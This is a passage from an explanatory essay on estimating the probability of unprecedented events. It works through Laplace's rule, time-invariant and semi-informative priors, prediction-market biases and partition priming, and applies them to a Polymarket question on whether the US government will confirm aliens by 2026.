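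A question with a deadline usually covers several trials, so we need the chance of at least one success in the next m. Under a uniform prior, n failures leave the unknown rate p with a density proportional to (1−p)^n. The chance that the next m trials also fail is

∫ (1−p)^(n+m) dp / ∫ (1−p)^n dp = [1/(n+m+1)] / [1/(n+1)] = (n+1)/(n+m+1)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Subtracting this from 1 gives

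P(at least one success in the next m trials) = m/(n+m+1)

After ten empty years, the chance of the event in the next ten is therefore 10/21, or 48%. A common shortcut applies the coming year's 1/12 chance to all ten years, which gives 1 − (11/12)^10, or 58%. This is too high because each further empty year should lower our estimate of p, while the shortcut keeps it fixed. The RAND Forecasting Initiative describes a version of the shortcut with daily trials. The shortcut's error is small when the record is much longer than the period ahead.

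But it isn't obvious why a trial should last a year, or a day. The table gives the chance of the event in the coming year for each trial length.

| Record so far | Yearly trials | Daily trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2, or 50% | 365/366, or 99.7% |
| 1 empty year | 1/3, or 33% | 365/731, or 49.9% |
| 10 empty years | 1/12, or 8.3% | 365/4,016, or 9.1% |
| 79 empty years | 1/81, or 1.23% | 365/29,201, or 1.25% |

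The answers differ at the top of the table because the priors differ. Someone who uses yearly trials starts out thinking the event is as likely as not to happen in the first year, while someone who uses daily trials thinks the same about the first day. By the last row, which covers roughly the time since the flying saucer reports of 1947, the long record has almost removed the difference. But the two people agree partly because both started with far too high a probability of alien confirmation, so their agreement doesn't make 1.2% a good estimate.

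### A rule without trials

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates the problem with two seismologists in a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. One counts the decade as a single trial and gives another quiet decade a 2/3 chance. The other counts ten yearly trials and gives the same outcome an 11/21 chance, or 52%.

Their solution is to make the trials shorter and shorter. Suppose there are k trials per year and T years have passed without the event. The formula for m trials gives the next t years a probability of

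kt/(kT + kt + 1) = t/(T + t + 1/k)

As k grows, 1/k disappears, leaving

P(event within t years) = t/(T+t)

Sevilla and Erdil write the same result as a (1 + t/T)^(−1) chance of no event in a further time t, after a time T without one. Only the ratio of t to T matters, so we get the same answer whether we measure time in years or seconds. When t equals T, the chance is 1/2, so the seismologists' chance of another quiet decade is 1/2.

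If the event has happened before, Sevilla and Erdil assume that it occurs at random with a constant average rate of λ per year, which makes the chance of none in t years e^(−λt). They give λ a prior density proportional to 1/λ, because this prior stays the same when we change the unit of time. After S events in T years, the density becomes proportional to λ^(S−1) e^(−λT), and averaging e^(−λt) over it gives

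P(no event in the next t years) = (1 + t/T)^(−S)

With S = 0 this equals 1, which would mean the event could never happen. Haldane's prior had the same problem. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one imaginary success, which changes the exponent to −(S+1). If the record starts at the first known event, that event was bound to be included and gives no information about the rate, so they leave it out and the exponent goes back to −S.

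They apply this to earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile. In 2022, someone who knew only of the one in September 2015 had a record of about seven years, with 7.5 years left until 2030. The chance of another before 2030 was then 7.5/14.5, or 52%. If we use the last three earthquakes instead, the record is 12 years long. Their worked example omits the imaginary success and gives 62%, but the rule they recommend includes it and gives 77%. The difference is large because there are so few events.

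With this rule, we don't have to choose what counts as a trial, but we still have to choose a start date. If we start counting 10 years ago, an event that has never happened has a 1/11 chance of happening next year. If we start 79 years ago, the chance is 1/80, and if we start 400 years ago, it is 1/401. The rule also works poorly when the record has just begun. As the length of the record, T, approaches zero, t/(T+t) approaches 1, so the rule makes the event almost certain in the next period, t, however short. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using the rule when the record is much shorter than the period ahead, or when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

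### How high could the rate be?

Doctors often want an upper limit on a risk instead of a best estimate. If an event hasn't happened in n trials, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on its probability p at about 3/n. The exact limit solves (1−p)^n = 0.05, or n ln(1−p) ≈ −3. The rule replaces ln(1−p) with −p, which is accurate only when p is small. After 79 empty years, the rule gives a limit of 3.8% a year, and the exact limit is 3.7%. After ten trials, the rule gives 30%, and the exact limit is 26%. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule only for more than 30 trials.

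The limit is a poor substitute for a probability. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* considers a new contrast agent, a substance radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives a limit of 1.8%, which is 12 times the old agent's risk, although nothing suggests that the new agent is worse.

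The article instead chooses a prior with an average equal to the old agent's rate of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the new rate is below 0.75%. The beta prior that meets these conditions is equivalent to adding about 0.042 imagined reactions in 28 imagined patients to the data. After the 167 real patients, the chance that the next one has a reaction is 0.022%.

This estimate seems too low. Even with the old agent, a group of 167 patients would have no serious reactions 78% of the time, so one such group is only weak evidence that the new agent is safer. Yet that result cuts the estimate to a seventh, because the prior contains only a small fraction of an imagined reaction.

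The article is more convincing about the danger of using an upper limit as if it were the rate. One author's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had given about 13,000 correct negative results and no earlier positives. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000. Using the rule of three's limit as the false-positive rate gives a 1.8% chance that she had it, while the article's estimate of 1 in 14,000 gives 5.3%. Using the limit therefore made a serious illness look about a third as likely, even though a high estimate of the error rate seems cautious.

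### A better probability for the first trial

Laplace's rule gives estimates that are far too high for the chance that the Gherkin, a London tower completed in 2003, will collapse. Before the tower's first year, the rule would have given a 50% chance of collapse within the year. After the tower had stood for 19 years, the rule would still have given a 1/21 chance of collapse in the next year. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* uses this example to show that the rule leaves out what people already know when the record starts, such as how rarely new buildings fall down.

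Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, replaces the initial 1/2 with a probability based on reference classes and common sense. He uses this method to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive, meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. The method requires four choices: a start date, a definition of a trial, the probability of success on the first trial, and a number of imagined successes.

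Let the first-trial probability be 1/N and the number of imagined successes v. A beta prior with a = v and a + b = vN has the right average. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

v/(vN + n) = 1/(N + n/v)

For example, suppose a traveller has spent ten dry days in an unfamiliar country, and take v = 1. If they started with a 1/2 chance of rain each day, they now give rain tomorrow a 1/12 chance. If they started with 1/50, they now give it 1/60. The second estimate changes little because ten dry days hardly surprise someone who expected little rain.

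The number of imagined successes controls how fast the estimate falls. Starting from 1/100, a hundred failures lower it to 1/1,100 if v = 0.1, to 1/200 if v = 1 and only to 1/110 if v = 10. Davidson finds the first change much too large and the last much too small, and mostly uses v = 1. The probability of at least one success in the next m trials is then

m/(N + n + m − 1)

With N = 2, this is the same as the formula for a uniform prior. For any N, the formula gives a 50% chance of success within the first N − 1 trials, which makes N easier to choose. If a quarter of the problems in a reference class were solved within 20 years, we can set 20/(N + 19) equal to 1/4 and get N = 61.

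Davidson had no close match for AGI, so he used several loose ones. A notable open mathematical conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being solved each year. Eleven ambitious technologies that scientific fields set out to develop took a median of 75 years, though a list of only successes makes such projects look easier than they are. Davidson settled on a first-trial probability between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as the central figure. Using 1/300 and the 64 years without AGI since 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, the chance of AGI in the next 16 years was 16/379, or 4.2%, compared with 20% under Laplace's rule.

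The following figures from the report show how that chance, for AGI by 2036, depends on the start date.

| First-trial probability | Start in 2000 | Start in 1956 | Start in 1650 | Start in 5000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% | 0.23% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.20% |

When the first-trial probability is low, it makes little difference whether we start counting trials in 1956 or 2000. Redefining a trial can matter more. Davidson's central estimate rose from 4% to 8% when each trial was a 1% increase in total research effort, and to 15% when trials were based on the computing power used to train the largest system. Choosing among these definitions means making a substantive assumption about what drives progress. The AI estimates are now out of date because they left out all evidence of how close AGI was. Forethought's *Tom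 Davidson* page lists a September 2026 article arguing that data shortages will slow an "intelligence explosion" but won't prevent it.

Changing the unit of time, such as from years to months, does not affect the forecast if the same fact sets the first-trial probability. Suppose a reference class suggests a 10% chance of success in the first 20 years. N is then 181 with yearly trials and 2,161 with monthly trials. After 79 years without a success, the chance of success in the coming year is 1/260, or 0.38%, in both cases.

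This works because N − 1 trials is the median wait that someone expects at the start. If we call that wait K and measure it in years, the formula becomes

P(event within t years) = t/(T + t + K)

With a uniform prior, K is one year if trials are yearly and one day if they are daily. Sevilla and Erdil's rule sets K to zero. People who chose a trial length were therefore choosing K without thinking about it. Davidson improves on this by asking what K should be.

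### Competing classes, changing rates and start dates

Critics object that forecasters can choose a reference class to get the answer they want. The course notes describe an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning the 2016 election. Its reference class was candidates who are good with the media but "could never be president". No such candidate had won, so the base rate was 0%, which the article raised to 3% because of Trump's strong polls. The definition of the class already contained the conclusion, as it does when a sceptic places UFOs in the class of things that only cranks believe.

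The notes recommend either using the simplest classes available or averaging over many, so that no single choice dominates. This makes the answer harder to rig, but someone still has to choose the classes and how to average them. Suppose one class gives a chance of 1 in 80 and another gives one in a million. The ordinary average is 1 in 160, while averaging their logarithms gives about 1 in 9,000. Choosing between classes is much like choosing between partitions, as White's argument from frequencies suggested.

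Rates can also change. Baum and colleagues give the example of Cleveland's baseball team, which had won two World Series in 114 years, or 1.8% per year. Bookmakers gave it a one in six chance for 2018 because the team was good that year. The chance of nuclear war also rises and falls with international tension and leaders' attitudes. For alien life, finding nothing in 1950 is weak evidence about what today's telescopes might find.

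Davidson weights years by population, economic growth or technological progress, so that years when less was happening count for less. This reduces the nearly 7,000 years from 5000 BC to 1956 to between 139 and 220 trials. Davidson also tried models in which AGI requires several steps in order. In these models, the chance of success starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly falls, but after a few decades it is within a factor of two of the simpler model's. This supports using the simpler model only when a forecaster has no idea how many steps remain. A forecaster who has evidence that the last step is near should use that evidence.

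All these formulas also assume that the event will happen eventually, because t/(T + t + K) approaches 1 as t grows. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge this assumption, which is much more doubtful for alien visitors than for earthquakes. We can drop it by starting with a credence of w that the event will never happen, as with the rate of exactly zero for alien sightings. If the event can happen, the chance of T empty years is K/(T + K). With w = 1/2, a K of one year and 79 empty years, the credence that it can happen falls to 1/81. The chance for next year is then 1/81 times 1/81, or about 0.015%, compared with 1.23% before. With a K of 180 years, the same change only lowers the chance from 0.38% to 0.16%, because 79 empty years are weaker evidence that the event is impossible if we expected a long wait.

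Start dates can also be abused. Anyone who wants a high probability of alien confirmation can start the record at a recent burst of publicity. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends starting when the event became much more likely, which for nuclear war is when a second country acquired nuclear weapons. If no date stands out, it suggests averaging over several plausible ones. A well-chosen K also reduces the effect of the start date. Under Sevilla and Erdil's rule, moving the start from 79 years ago to nine years ago raises next year's chance from 1.25% to 10%. With a K of 180 years, it rises only from 0.38% to 0.53%.

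## What forecasting records and experiments show

A forecaster who can't settle on a reference class for a new question could fall back on the very broad class of all yes-or-no questions previously put to forecasters. In recent records, far fewer than half of those questions turned out yes, so a sensible starting point for someone who knew nothing else about the question would be well below one half.

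### How often the answer is yes

Polymarket is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated outcome occurs and nothing if it doesn't. Protos' *This bot only bets ‘No’ on Polymarket* reports, citing Polymarket's own accuracy page, that 26.7% of all resolved markets ended in yes and 73.3% in no.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) gives the share for two smaller sets of questions that researchers use to test AI forecasters. One comes from a 2025 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, and the other is a sample of 200 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects questions from several sites.

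| Questions | Asked | Number | Resolved yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus tournament | April to June 2025 | 113 | 22% |
| ForecastBench, from Polymarket | October and November 2025 | 126 | 11% |
| ForecastBench, from Manifold | same | 44 | 18% |
| ForecastBench, from Metaculus | same | 20 | 15% |
| ForecastBench, from the RAND Forecasting Initiative | same | 10 | 0% |

About 12% of the 200 ForecastBench questions resolved yes. Murphy used only questions that had resolved by 10 April 2026, about 100 of the 250 in each round. That probably makes the share of yes too high, if anything, because a question with a distant deadline can close early if the event happens but usually stays open until the deadline if it doesn't.

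These shares depend on how people write the questions. If a site where 12% of questions resolve yes changed every "will X happen?" to "will X fail to happen?", 88% would resolve yes. Murphy's sample has an example among the questions that ForecastBench builds from Wikipedia pages. Twenty asked whether a vaccine for some disease would exist by a date one to three months away, and all resolved no. Five asked whether a swimmer would still hold a world record, and all resolved yes. Nothing changed in either group, so the answers differed only because of the wording.

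The share of markets that resolve yes also depends on how finely a site divides its subjects. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, explain that Polymarket groups related markets under a heading. Under "Presidential Election Winner 2024", each candidate had a separate yes-or-no market. If exactly one of n markets under a heading resolves yes, the share is 1/n. Weather headings have 7.75 markets on average, so if one market under each heading resolves yes, the share is about 13%. The partition problem arises here too, because the site's staff choose how to divide the temperature range, and narrower bands would lower the share further.

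Knowing that few markets end in yes is not much use to a trader who can see the price. The artist and programmer Sterling Crispin released a bot called Nothing Ever Happens that buys only "no" on Polymarket. At the average rate, a "no" is worth 73.3 cents, so Crispin capped the bot's purchase price at 65 cents. But "no" costs that little only where traders see a good chance of yes, and there is no reason to expect 73.3% of those markets to end in no. Protos describes the bot as losing money.

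### What a constant forecast costs

The Brier score is the squared error that Pettigrew used to limit a person's worst-case loss. Forecasters use it to keep score over many questions, and lower is better. Suppose a share q of the questions resolves yes and someone answers c to every one. The average cost is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c²

Multiplying this out gives c² − 2qc + q, which we can rewrite as

(c − q)² + q(1 − q)

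The second term doesn't depend on the forecast. The first is zero when c = q, so the best constant forecast is the base rate. Answering one half gives a penalty of 0.25, whatever q is.

| Share of yes | Cost of answering one half | Cost of answering the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 35% | 0.25 | 0.2275 |
| 26.7% | 0.25 | 0.196 |
| 12% | 0.25 | 0.106 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Even a base rate from a somewhat different set of questions can give a better score than answering one half. Applying the 12% from ForecastBench to all of Polymarket, where 26.7% of questions resolved yes, would give a Brier score of 0.217, compared with 0.25 for one half (lower is better). But if the questions had the opposite wording and 88% resolved yes, answering 12% would score 0.68. Answering one half therefore protects a forecaster who has no idea which way round the question is, such as someone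 asked whether bloxors are greeblic. Hardly anyone asked about UFOs knows that little.

A prior of 50% also does well when the two answers are close to symmetric. ForecastBench includes questions on whether a company's share price will be higher on a later date than it is now, and Murphy considers a forecast near 50% the best anyone can do, because share prices move almost at random. Only 33% of the 40 share-price questions in the sample resolved yes, but this is weak evidence against 50% because shares tend to rise and fall together.

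Reading the questions improves forecasts much more than choosing the best single probability to give them all. On Murphy's 200 questions from forecasting sites, the crowd's forecasts (market prices, or the community forecast on Metaculus) had a Brier score of about 0.034, where lower is better. The best single probability would have scored about three times as high.

However, the Brier score hardly changes between one very small probability and another. Suppose 1 in 1,000 questions of some kind resolves yes. Always answering 1 in 1,000 gives an average score of 0.000999, and always answering one in a billion gives 0.001. The second answer is too low by a factor of a million, but its score is only about a thousandth worse. Murphy's AI forecaster normally can't submit anything below 2%, and the penalty for answering 2% on a question that resolves no is only 0.0004. So a good Brier score shows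 that a forecaster can recognise unlikely events, but not whether their 0.1% should have been a thousand times lower.

### Small probabilities in markets

To see whether small probabilities are accurate, we have to check calibration directly. A forecaster or market is well calibrated if events it gives 5% happen 5% of the time. The LessWrong post *Empirical calibration of Polymarket* groups 7,661 resolved markets by price and counts how many in each group resolved yes. It finds good calibration at the extremes, but its lowest group covers 0 to 5%, so it doesn't distinguish a contract at 0.1% from one at 4%.

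Larger datasets allow finer groups, and they usually show that cheap contracts are overpriced. Economists call this the favorite-longshot bias, known from horse racing for decades: bets on unlikely outcomes (longshots) return less on average than bets on likely ones (favorites). In *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets*, Becker analysed 72.1 million trades from 2021 to 2025 on Kalshi, a US prediction market. Contracts at 5 cents won 4.18% of the time. Buyers of "yes" at 1 cent lost 41% of their money on average, so about 0.59% of those contracts won. But buyers of "no" at 1 cent gained 23% on average, so about 1.23% of those won.

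The difference between "yes" and "no" suggests that many people like betting that something will happen. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, finds the same pattern in 41.6 million Kalshi trades, where traders bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly settle "no". This bias is relevant to a UFO confirmation question, where "yes" is both the cheap and the exciting bet.

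How large the bias is depends a good deal on the averaging. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2025), in *Makers and Takers*, used over 300,000 Kalshi prices and found that buyers of contracts under 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe looked at 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026 and got three different answers for purchases below 10 cents:

- a loss of 6.3% when every market counts equally
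- a loss of 19.3% when every dollar counts equally, with a 95% interval from a 47% loss to an 8% gain
- a gain of 4.1% when every heading counts equally, however many markets it contains.

Returns on longshots also varied by subject. In politics, longshot buyers lost 16% with markets weighted equally and 46% with dollars weighted equally. In sports, they gained 2% and 18%, but both estimates are too uncertain to rule out a loss. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) notes that earlier researchers had found a reverse bias in betting on baseball and ice hockey.

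Percentage losses overstate these errors for someone who wants a probability rather than a profit. Across all Polymarket purchases below 10 cents, the average price was 0.23 percentage points too high. An error of that size hardly matters for an event with a 5% chance, but it would more than triple the estimate for an event with a 0.1% chance.

### Money tied up until the deadline

Traders may leave a price too high partly because betting against an unlikely event ties up a lot of money for a small gain. Suppose an event is impossible, its contract has a year to run, and "yes" costs 3 cents. A trader who knows this can buy "no" for 97 cents and collect $1 a year later, a return of 3.1%. If a savings account pays 4%, the trade isn't worth making, and the price can stay at 3 cents.

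Let p be the true probability and r the interest the money could have earned by the deadline. Betting against the event pays better than the bank only if the price of "yes" is above

1 − (1 − p)/(1 + r)

If interest is 4% a year and p is zero, this limit is 3.8 cents a year before the deadline, 2 cents at six months and 0.3 cents at one month. A price of 3 cents on a year-long question is therefore consistent with a true probability of either 3% or one in a billion. Fees and the risk of a dispute over the wording raise the limit, and it is lower if the exchange pays interest on traders' money.

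The arithmetic is sound, but it probably explains only part of the measured bias. It applies equally to a cheap "yes" and a cheap "no", yet Becker found opposite results for the two at 1 cent. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also compared markets where traders need different amounts of cash. Under some Polymarket headings, a person who bets against several rival outcomes can back all the bets with the same money, since at most one outcome can happen. If tied-up money were the main cause of the bias, longshot buyers should lose less under those headings, but they did not lose less.

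The timing of the bias gives the idea some support. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, find that longshots on the day's maximum temperature are overpriced mainly when settlement is far off. But a daily weather contract is probably too short for the interest to matter much. In the last 12 hours, they find a much larger error, with favorites overpriced. Bürgi and colleagues attribute the Kalshi bias to modest disagreement among traders and a slight tendency to overstate small probabilities, with no role for tied-up money.

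A low price can also understate an event's probability if some traders know more than the rest. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* reports that 52% of the bets it classed as longshots won in markets on military and defence events, compared with 25% in political markets generally. The report treats this difference as a possible sign of inside information. Government employees would presumably hear of an alien confirmation before the public, so a sudden jump in the price of a contract on that event would deserve more attention than the contract's usual price.

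An individual forecaster's record is nearly useless for judging very low probabilities. Someone who gives 0.1% to each of 100 questions should expect an average of 0.1 yes outcomes, so almost any result fits. The eight excellent forecasters whose probabilities of a nuclear strike on London differed by a factor of four million could all have scored well on ordinary questions.

### How wording changes the number

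In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) tested more directly what people do when they have little to go on. They asked about the same event in two ways. Asking how likely Sunday is to be hotter than every other day next week suggests two cases, hotter or not. Asking how likely it is that the week's hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven. In a study of 94 people with three questions of this kind, 49% of answers to the many-case wording equalled one divided by the number of cases, such as 1/7. With the two-case wording, 19% of answers equalled that same fraction and another 19% were one half.

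To test whether the longer list just makes people give lower numbers, Fox and Rottenstreich also asked 42 people whether the hottest day would fall on a weekday, where counting days gives 5/7. This time the many-case wording raised the average from 61% to 72%.

*Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated four of the studies with 603 Americans. The table gives the median answers.

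| Event | Two-case wording | Many-case wording | Share from counting cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 24% | 15% | 14% |
| Michigan wins the scoring title in a seven-team lacrosse league | 20% | 15% | 14% |
| IBM's shares rise the most of 30 companies | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| The hottest day is a weekday | 60% | 71% | 71% |
| An applicant gets one of 10 jobs for 100 people | 70% | 50% | 10% |

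The medians all moved in the predicted direction, but the effects were mostly smaller than in 2003, and the difference for IBM could easily be chance. Ding and Feldman also offered participants an imaginary choice between $10 for certain and $50 if IBM came first. The wording made no clear difference, with 21% and 24% taking the bet. In the original study, where some participants played for real money, 23% took it under the two-case wording and 11% under the other. Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, but FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records it as mixed.

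Most people didn't answer 50% even though the question was worded as two cases. When asked how likely Sunday was to be hotter than any other day of the week, only 19% answered within five points of 50%, while 34% answered within five points of 1/7. The second group apparently considered the other six days even though the question didn't list them. Someone who says 50% about alien craft because "either they are or they aren't" applies a rule that most of these participants didn't apply to the weather.

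The IBM question also shows how badly people handle small chances. The average answer was 20% with one wording and 18% with the other, for an event with about a 3% chance. If people gave each of the 30 companies 18%, the total would be 540%. The medians are much closer to 3%, so a minority with very high answers accounts for most of the error.

Professional analysts face the same difficulty when they list events and ask an expert for the probability of each. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) found that the answers lean toward equal probabilities for every event listed. They suspect that people start from equal probabilities and don't adjust far enough. Suppose the final answer is a weighted average, with 30% of the weight on the equal share and 70% on the person's real opinion. Someone who really thinks a sighting has a 1% chance of being alien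 would then say about 16% if the list had two entries, and about 4% if it had ten.

The effect persists when people are asked for a range. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people gave lower and upper probabilities, and these shifted with the number of cases. Walley's model is designed to avoid this shift, but untrained people evidently don't reason according to that model.

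### When 50% means "no idea"

People sometimes answer 50% to mean that they don't know, rather than to give a probability. Surveys that ask about unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, often get an odd cluster of answers at exactly 50. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) ran two studies to find out why. The cluster appeared when people could write any number, but vanished when they chose from a scale with the options printed on it. The researchers attribute the cluster to people who have no idea of the answer, think "fifty-fifty" and write down 50.

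The two meanings have different consequences. For example, a person who really believes a disease has a 50% chance of killing them should make a will. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, therefore look for a way to redistribute the excess answers at 50 over the rest of the scale. A simpler approach is to ask people what they meant. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then to say whether the number was a good estimate or they didn't know the chances.

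The format also matters when people interpret probabilities. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,202 people in which the fifty-fifty cluster was less of a problem with numbers than with words alone.

A UFO survey that asks people to write a probability in a blank box would probably overstate how many think alien craft are as likely as not. A printed scale that went down to one in a million, with a separate box for "don't know", would measure their beliefs better. But the scale would also suggest its own partition of the possibilities, since people may take its middle as a hint.

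### Events without precedent

A forecasting record mixes questions about elections and share prices with a few about things that have never happened, so its overall share of yes answers mostly reflects the ordinary questions. The unusual ones are too few to give a precise rate on their own. ForecastBench included 20 questions about whether conflict in some country would rise to more than ten times its recent level, and none resolved yes. Even if the 20 were independent, the 95% upper limit on the rate of yes answers would be 14%. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a thousand independent questions would still have a 37% chance of producing no yes answers.

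People who write forecasting questions tend to pick events that are in the news and seem uncertain, so a strange event that gets a question may be more likely to happen than one nobody thought to ask about. But someone may also post a question about aliens because it will attract traders, regardless of how likely the event is. Without knowing why someone asked a question, we can't tell whether this selection raises or lowers the base rate.

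Forecasting sites can only score questions that someone can settle, such as whether NASA will confirm alien life by a certain date. If every such question resolved no for the next fifty years, we would have a good base rate for official announcements but still none for alien visits.

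## One dated UFO question answered by each method

Traders on Polymarket are betting on whether the US government will confirm by 31 December 2026 that aliens exist. The question resolves yes if the president, a member of the Cabinet, a member of the Joint Chiefs of Staff or any federal agency "definitively states that extraterrestrial life or technology exists". The Cabinet means the heads of the 15 executive departments and ten other officials, including the director of the CIA and the head of the Small Business Administration. On the US site, the executive branch has to verify the outcome. Accrue's *Will the US confirm that aliens exist by...?* reproduces the international rules, which also accept a consensus of credible reporting.

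A version with a deadline of 30 June settled as "no". On 4 October the December version stood at 7%, with "yes" at 7 cents and "no" at 94 cents. The correct answer pays $1. According to DeFi Rate's *Will Trump Confirm Aliens Exist Before 2027?*, the price stayed between 10% and 15% for about two months after the market opened in November 2025. It jumped to the low 20s in February, when Trump promised to release the government's UFO files, and was near 16% in late May. Trading continued after October, and on 1 December Humphries (2026) was still looking for good bets among the alien markets in *Strangest Prediction Markets in 2026*.

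The drop to 7% might look like growing doubt, but the approaching deadline explains nearly all of it. In early June, Accrue showed 15.5% with about 213 days to go. If the chance of a confirmation is the same every day, the price with 88 days to go should be

1 − (1 − 0.155)^(88/213) ≈ 6.7%

The government published four more batches of UFO files between those two dates, and they apparently changed few traders' minds.

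### The files

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, opened a website for the UFO files on 8 May. OPB's *UFO files spanning decades are released by Defense Department* (2026) reports that the first batch had more than 160 records and quotes Trump as saying "the people can decide for themselves". ABC News' *Pentagon releases declassified UFO files from various federal agencies* (2026) reports that some of the files go back to the late 1940s. By the third batch, on 12 June, the department had counted 1.7 billion hits on the site.

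A fourth batch in July added 40 videos and documents. The sixth, on 18 September, included papers on a little-known military programme that studied aerospace threats, according to CBS News' *Pentagon releases more UFO files, including documents on secretive military program* (2026). The eighth came out on 20 November with three videos from the Middle East, according to Anderson's *Pentagon UAP files part 8* (2026).

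MeriTalk's *Pentagon Begins Release of UAP Files* reports that officials described the material as unresolved cases, in which the government couldn't definitively say what people had seen. They said the reason may simply be a lack of data. The Pentagon reports its resolved cases separately, so the new files leave out any sightings that investigators identified as balloons, however many there were. A file that the government can't explain falls far short of a definitive statement that aliens exist.

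The White House's registration of the addresses aliens.gov and alien.gov in March was another misleading clue. DeFi Rate noted the registrations and suggested that such registrations often come before big announcements, but the White House's *Aliens* (2026), a page published in late May, is an interactive map of immigration arrests.

### Seven answers for 4 October

The table applies the main methods to the December question, using only what a forecaster could have known on 4 October.

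| Method | Chance of "yes" | Choice that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Bare indifference | 50% | Listing two cases |
| Time without a confirmation, from 1947 | 0.3% | Start date |
| Time without a confirmation, from 8 May 2026 | 37% | Start date |
| Walley's interval, from 1947 | 0 to 0.6% | Start date and number of imagined trials |
| Walley's interval, from 8 May 2026 | 0 to 54% | The same |
| Steps the event requires | 0.6% | Chance of a careless statement |
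| Market price | 7% | What traders are paying for |

Bare indifference gives 50% to a confirmation by 31 December because there are two cases, confirmation and no confirmation. In May the same reasoning gave 50% to a confirmation by 30 June. But a confirmation by 30 June would also count as one by 31 December, so giving both 50% leaves no chance of a first confirmation in the second half of the year. Someone who held both credences should have dropped to 0% for December when the June market settled as "no". If they said 50% again in October, they were ignoring what they had believed in May.

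The second and third rows use Sevilla and Erdil's formula, t/(T+t), where T is the time without the event and t is the time left. With 79 years behind us and 88 days (0.241 years) to go, the chance is

0.241 / (79 + 0.241) ≈ 0.30%

From 8 May to 4 October is 149 days, so if we start the clock with the first batch of files, the chance is

88 / (149 + 88) ≈ 37%

Changing only the start date makes the second answer about 120 times the first. Starting from Trump's February directive gives 28%, and starting from the 18 September batch, the last before 4 October, gives 85%.

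A later start date would make sense if the releases had made confirmation much more likely than it was in, say, 1985. They may have made it somewhat more likely, because officials now have to talk about UFOs regularly. But the 37% comes from a general rule, not from evidence about how much the releases matter. Under that rule, the remaining wait should be about as long as the wait so far, which after 149 days means an even chance of confirmation by 2 March 2027. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using the rule when there is good reason to expect a long wait, as there is here.

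Davidson's method includes that expectation, and the choice of start date then makes little difference to the answer. If we start by expecting a median wait of 180 years, the chance is 0.09% with the 1947 start and 0.13% with the May start. Someone who prefers 37% to 0.13% therefore has to argue that, when the first files came out, a confirmation was likely within months.

Walley's interval here treats each 88-day period as one trial. About 328 such periods have passed since 1947, all without a confirmation. Adding two imagined trials makes the upper limit 2/330, or 0.6%. Only 1.7 periods have passed since 8 May, so starting then makes the upper limit 2/3.7, or 54%. The lower limit is zero in both cases. An imprecise credence therefore still depends on the start date, although a person can include both dates in their set of probabilities, which gives a range from about 0.3% to 37%. At 7 cents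 for "yes" and 94 cents for "no", some probabilities in that range favor buying "yes" and others favor buying "no", so the range doesn't determine which to buy. The narrower interval from 1947 clearly favors buying "no".

### An estimate from the steps

There are three main ways the question could resolve yes:

1. Some UFOs are alien craft, officials have proof, and one of them says so in time.
2. Scientists find life somewhere else, such as microbes on Mars, and NASA calls the discovery definite in time.
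3. An official says that aliens exist without having proof, and Polymarket accepts the statement.

All the figures here are rough guesses. The first route multiplies a generous 1% chance that the UFO hypothesis is true, a 10% chance that officials have proof if it is, and a 5% chance that they reveal it within 88 days, which gives 0.005%. The 10% already allows for a good deal of secrecy. The Pentagon's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office, which investigates UFO reports, reviewed nearly eight decades of sightings and announced in March 2024 that it had found no evidence of extraterrestrial technology. Its director said much the same that November but acknowledged 21 cases he couldn't explain.

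The second route gives 0.1%. Researchers had published hints of past life on Mars and of unusual gases on a distant planet, but going from a hint to a definitive statement normally takes years.

The third route is the largest. Suppose there is a 2.5% chance that one of the eligible officials says something like "aliens are real" before the deadline, and a 20% chance that this is enough for a "yes". That adds 0.5 percentage points, for a total of about 0.6%. The 20% is low because of the word "definitively". DeFi Rate thinks that even Obama's "They're real" wouldn't have counted, given his later clarification.

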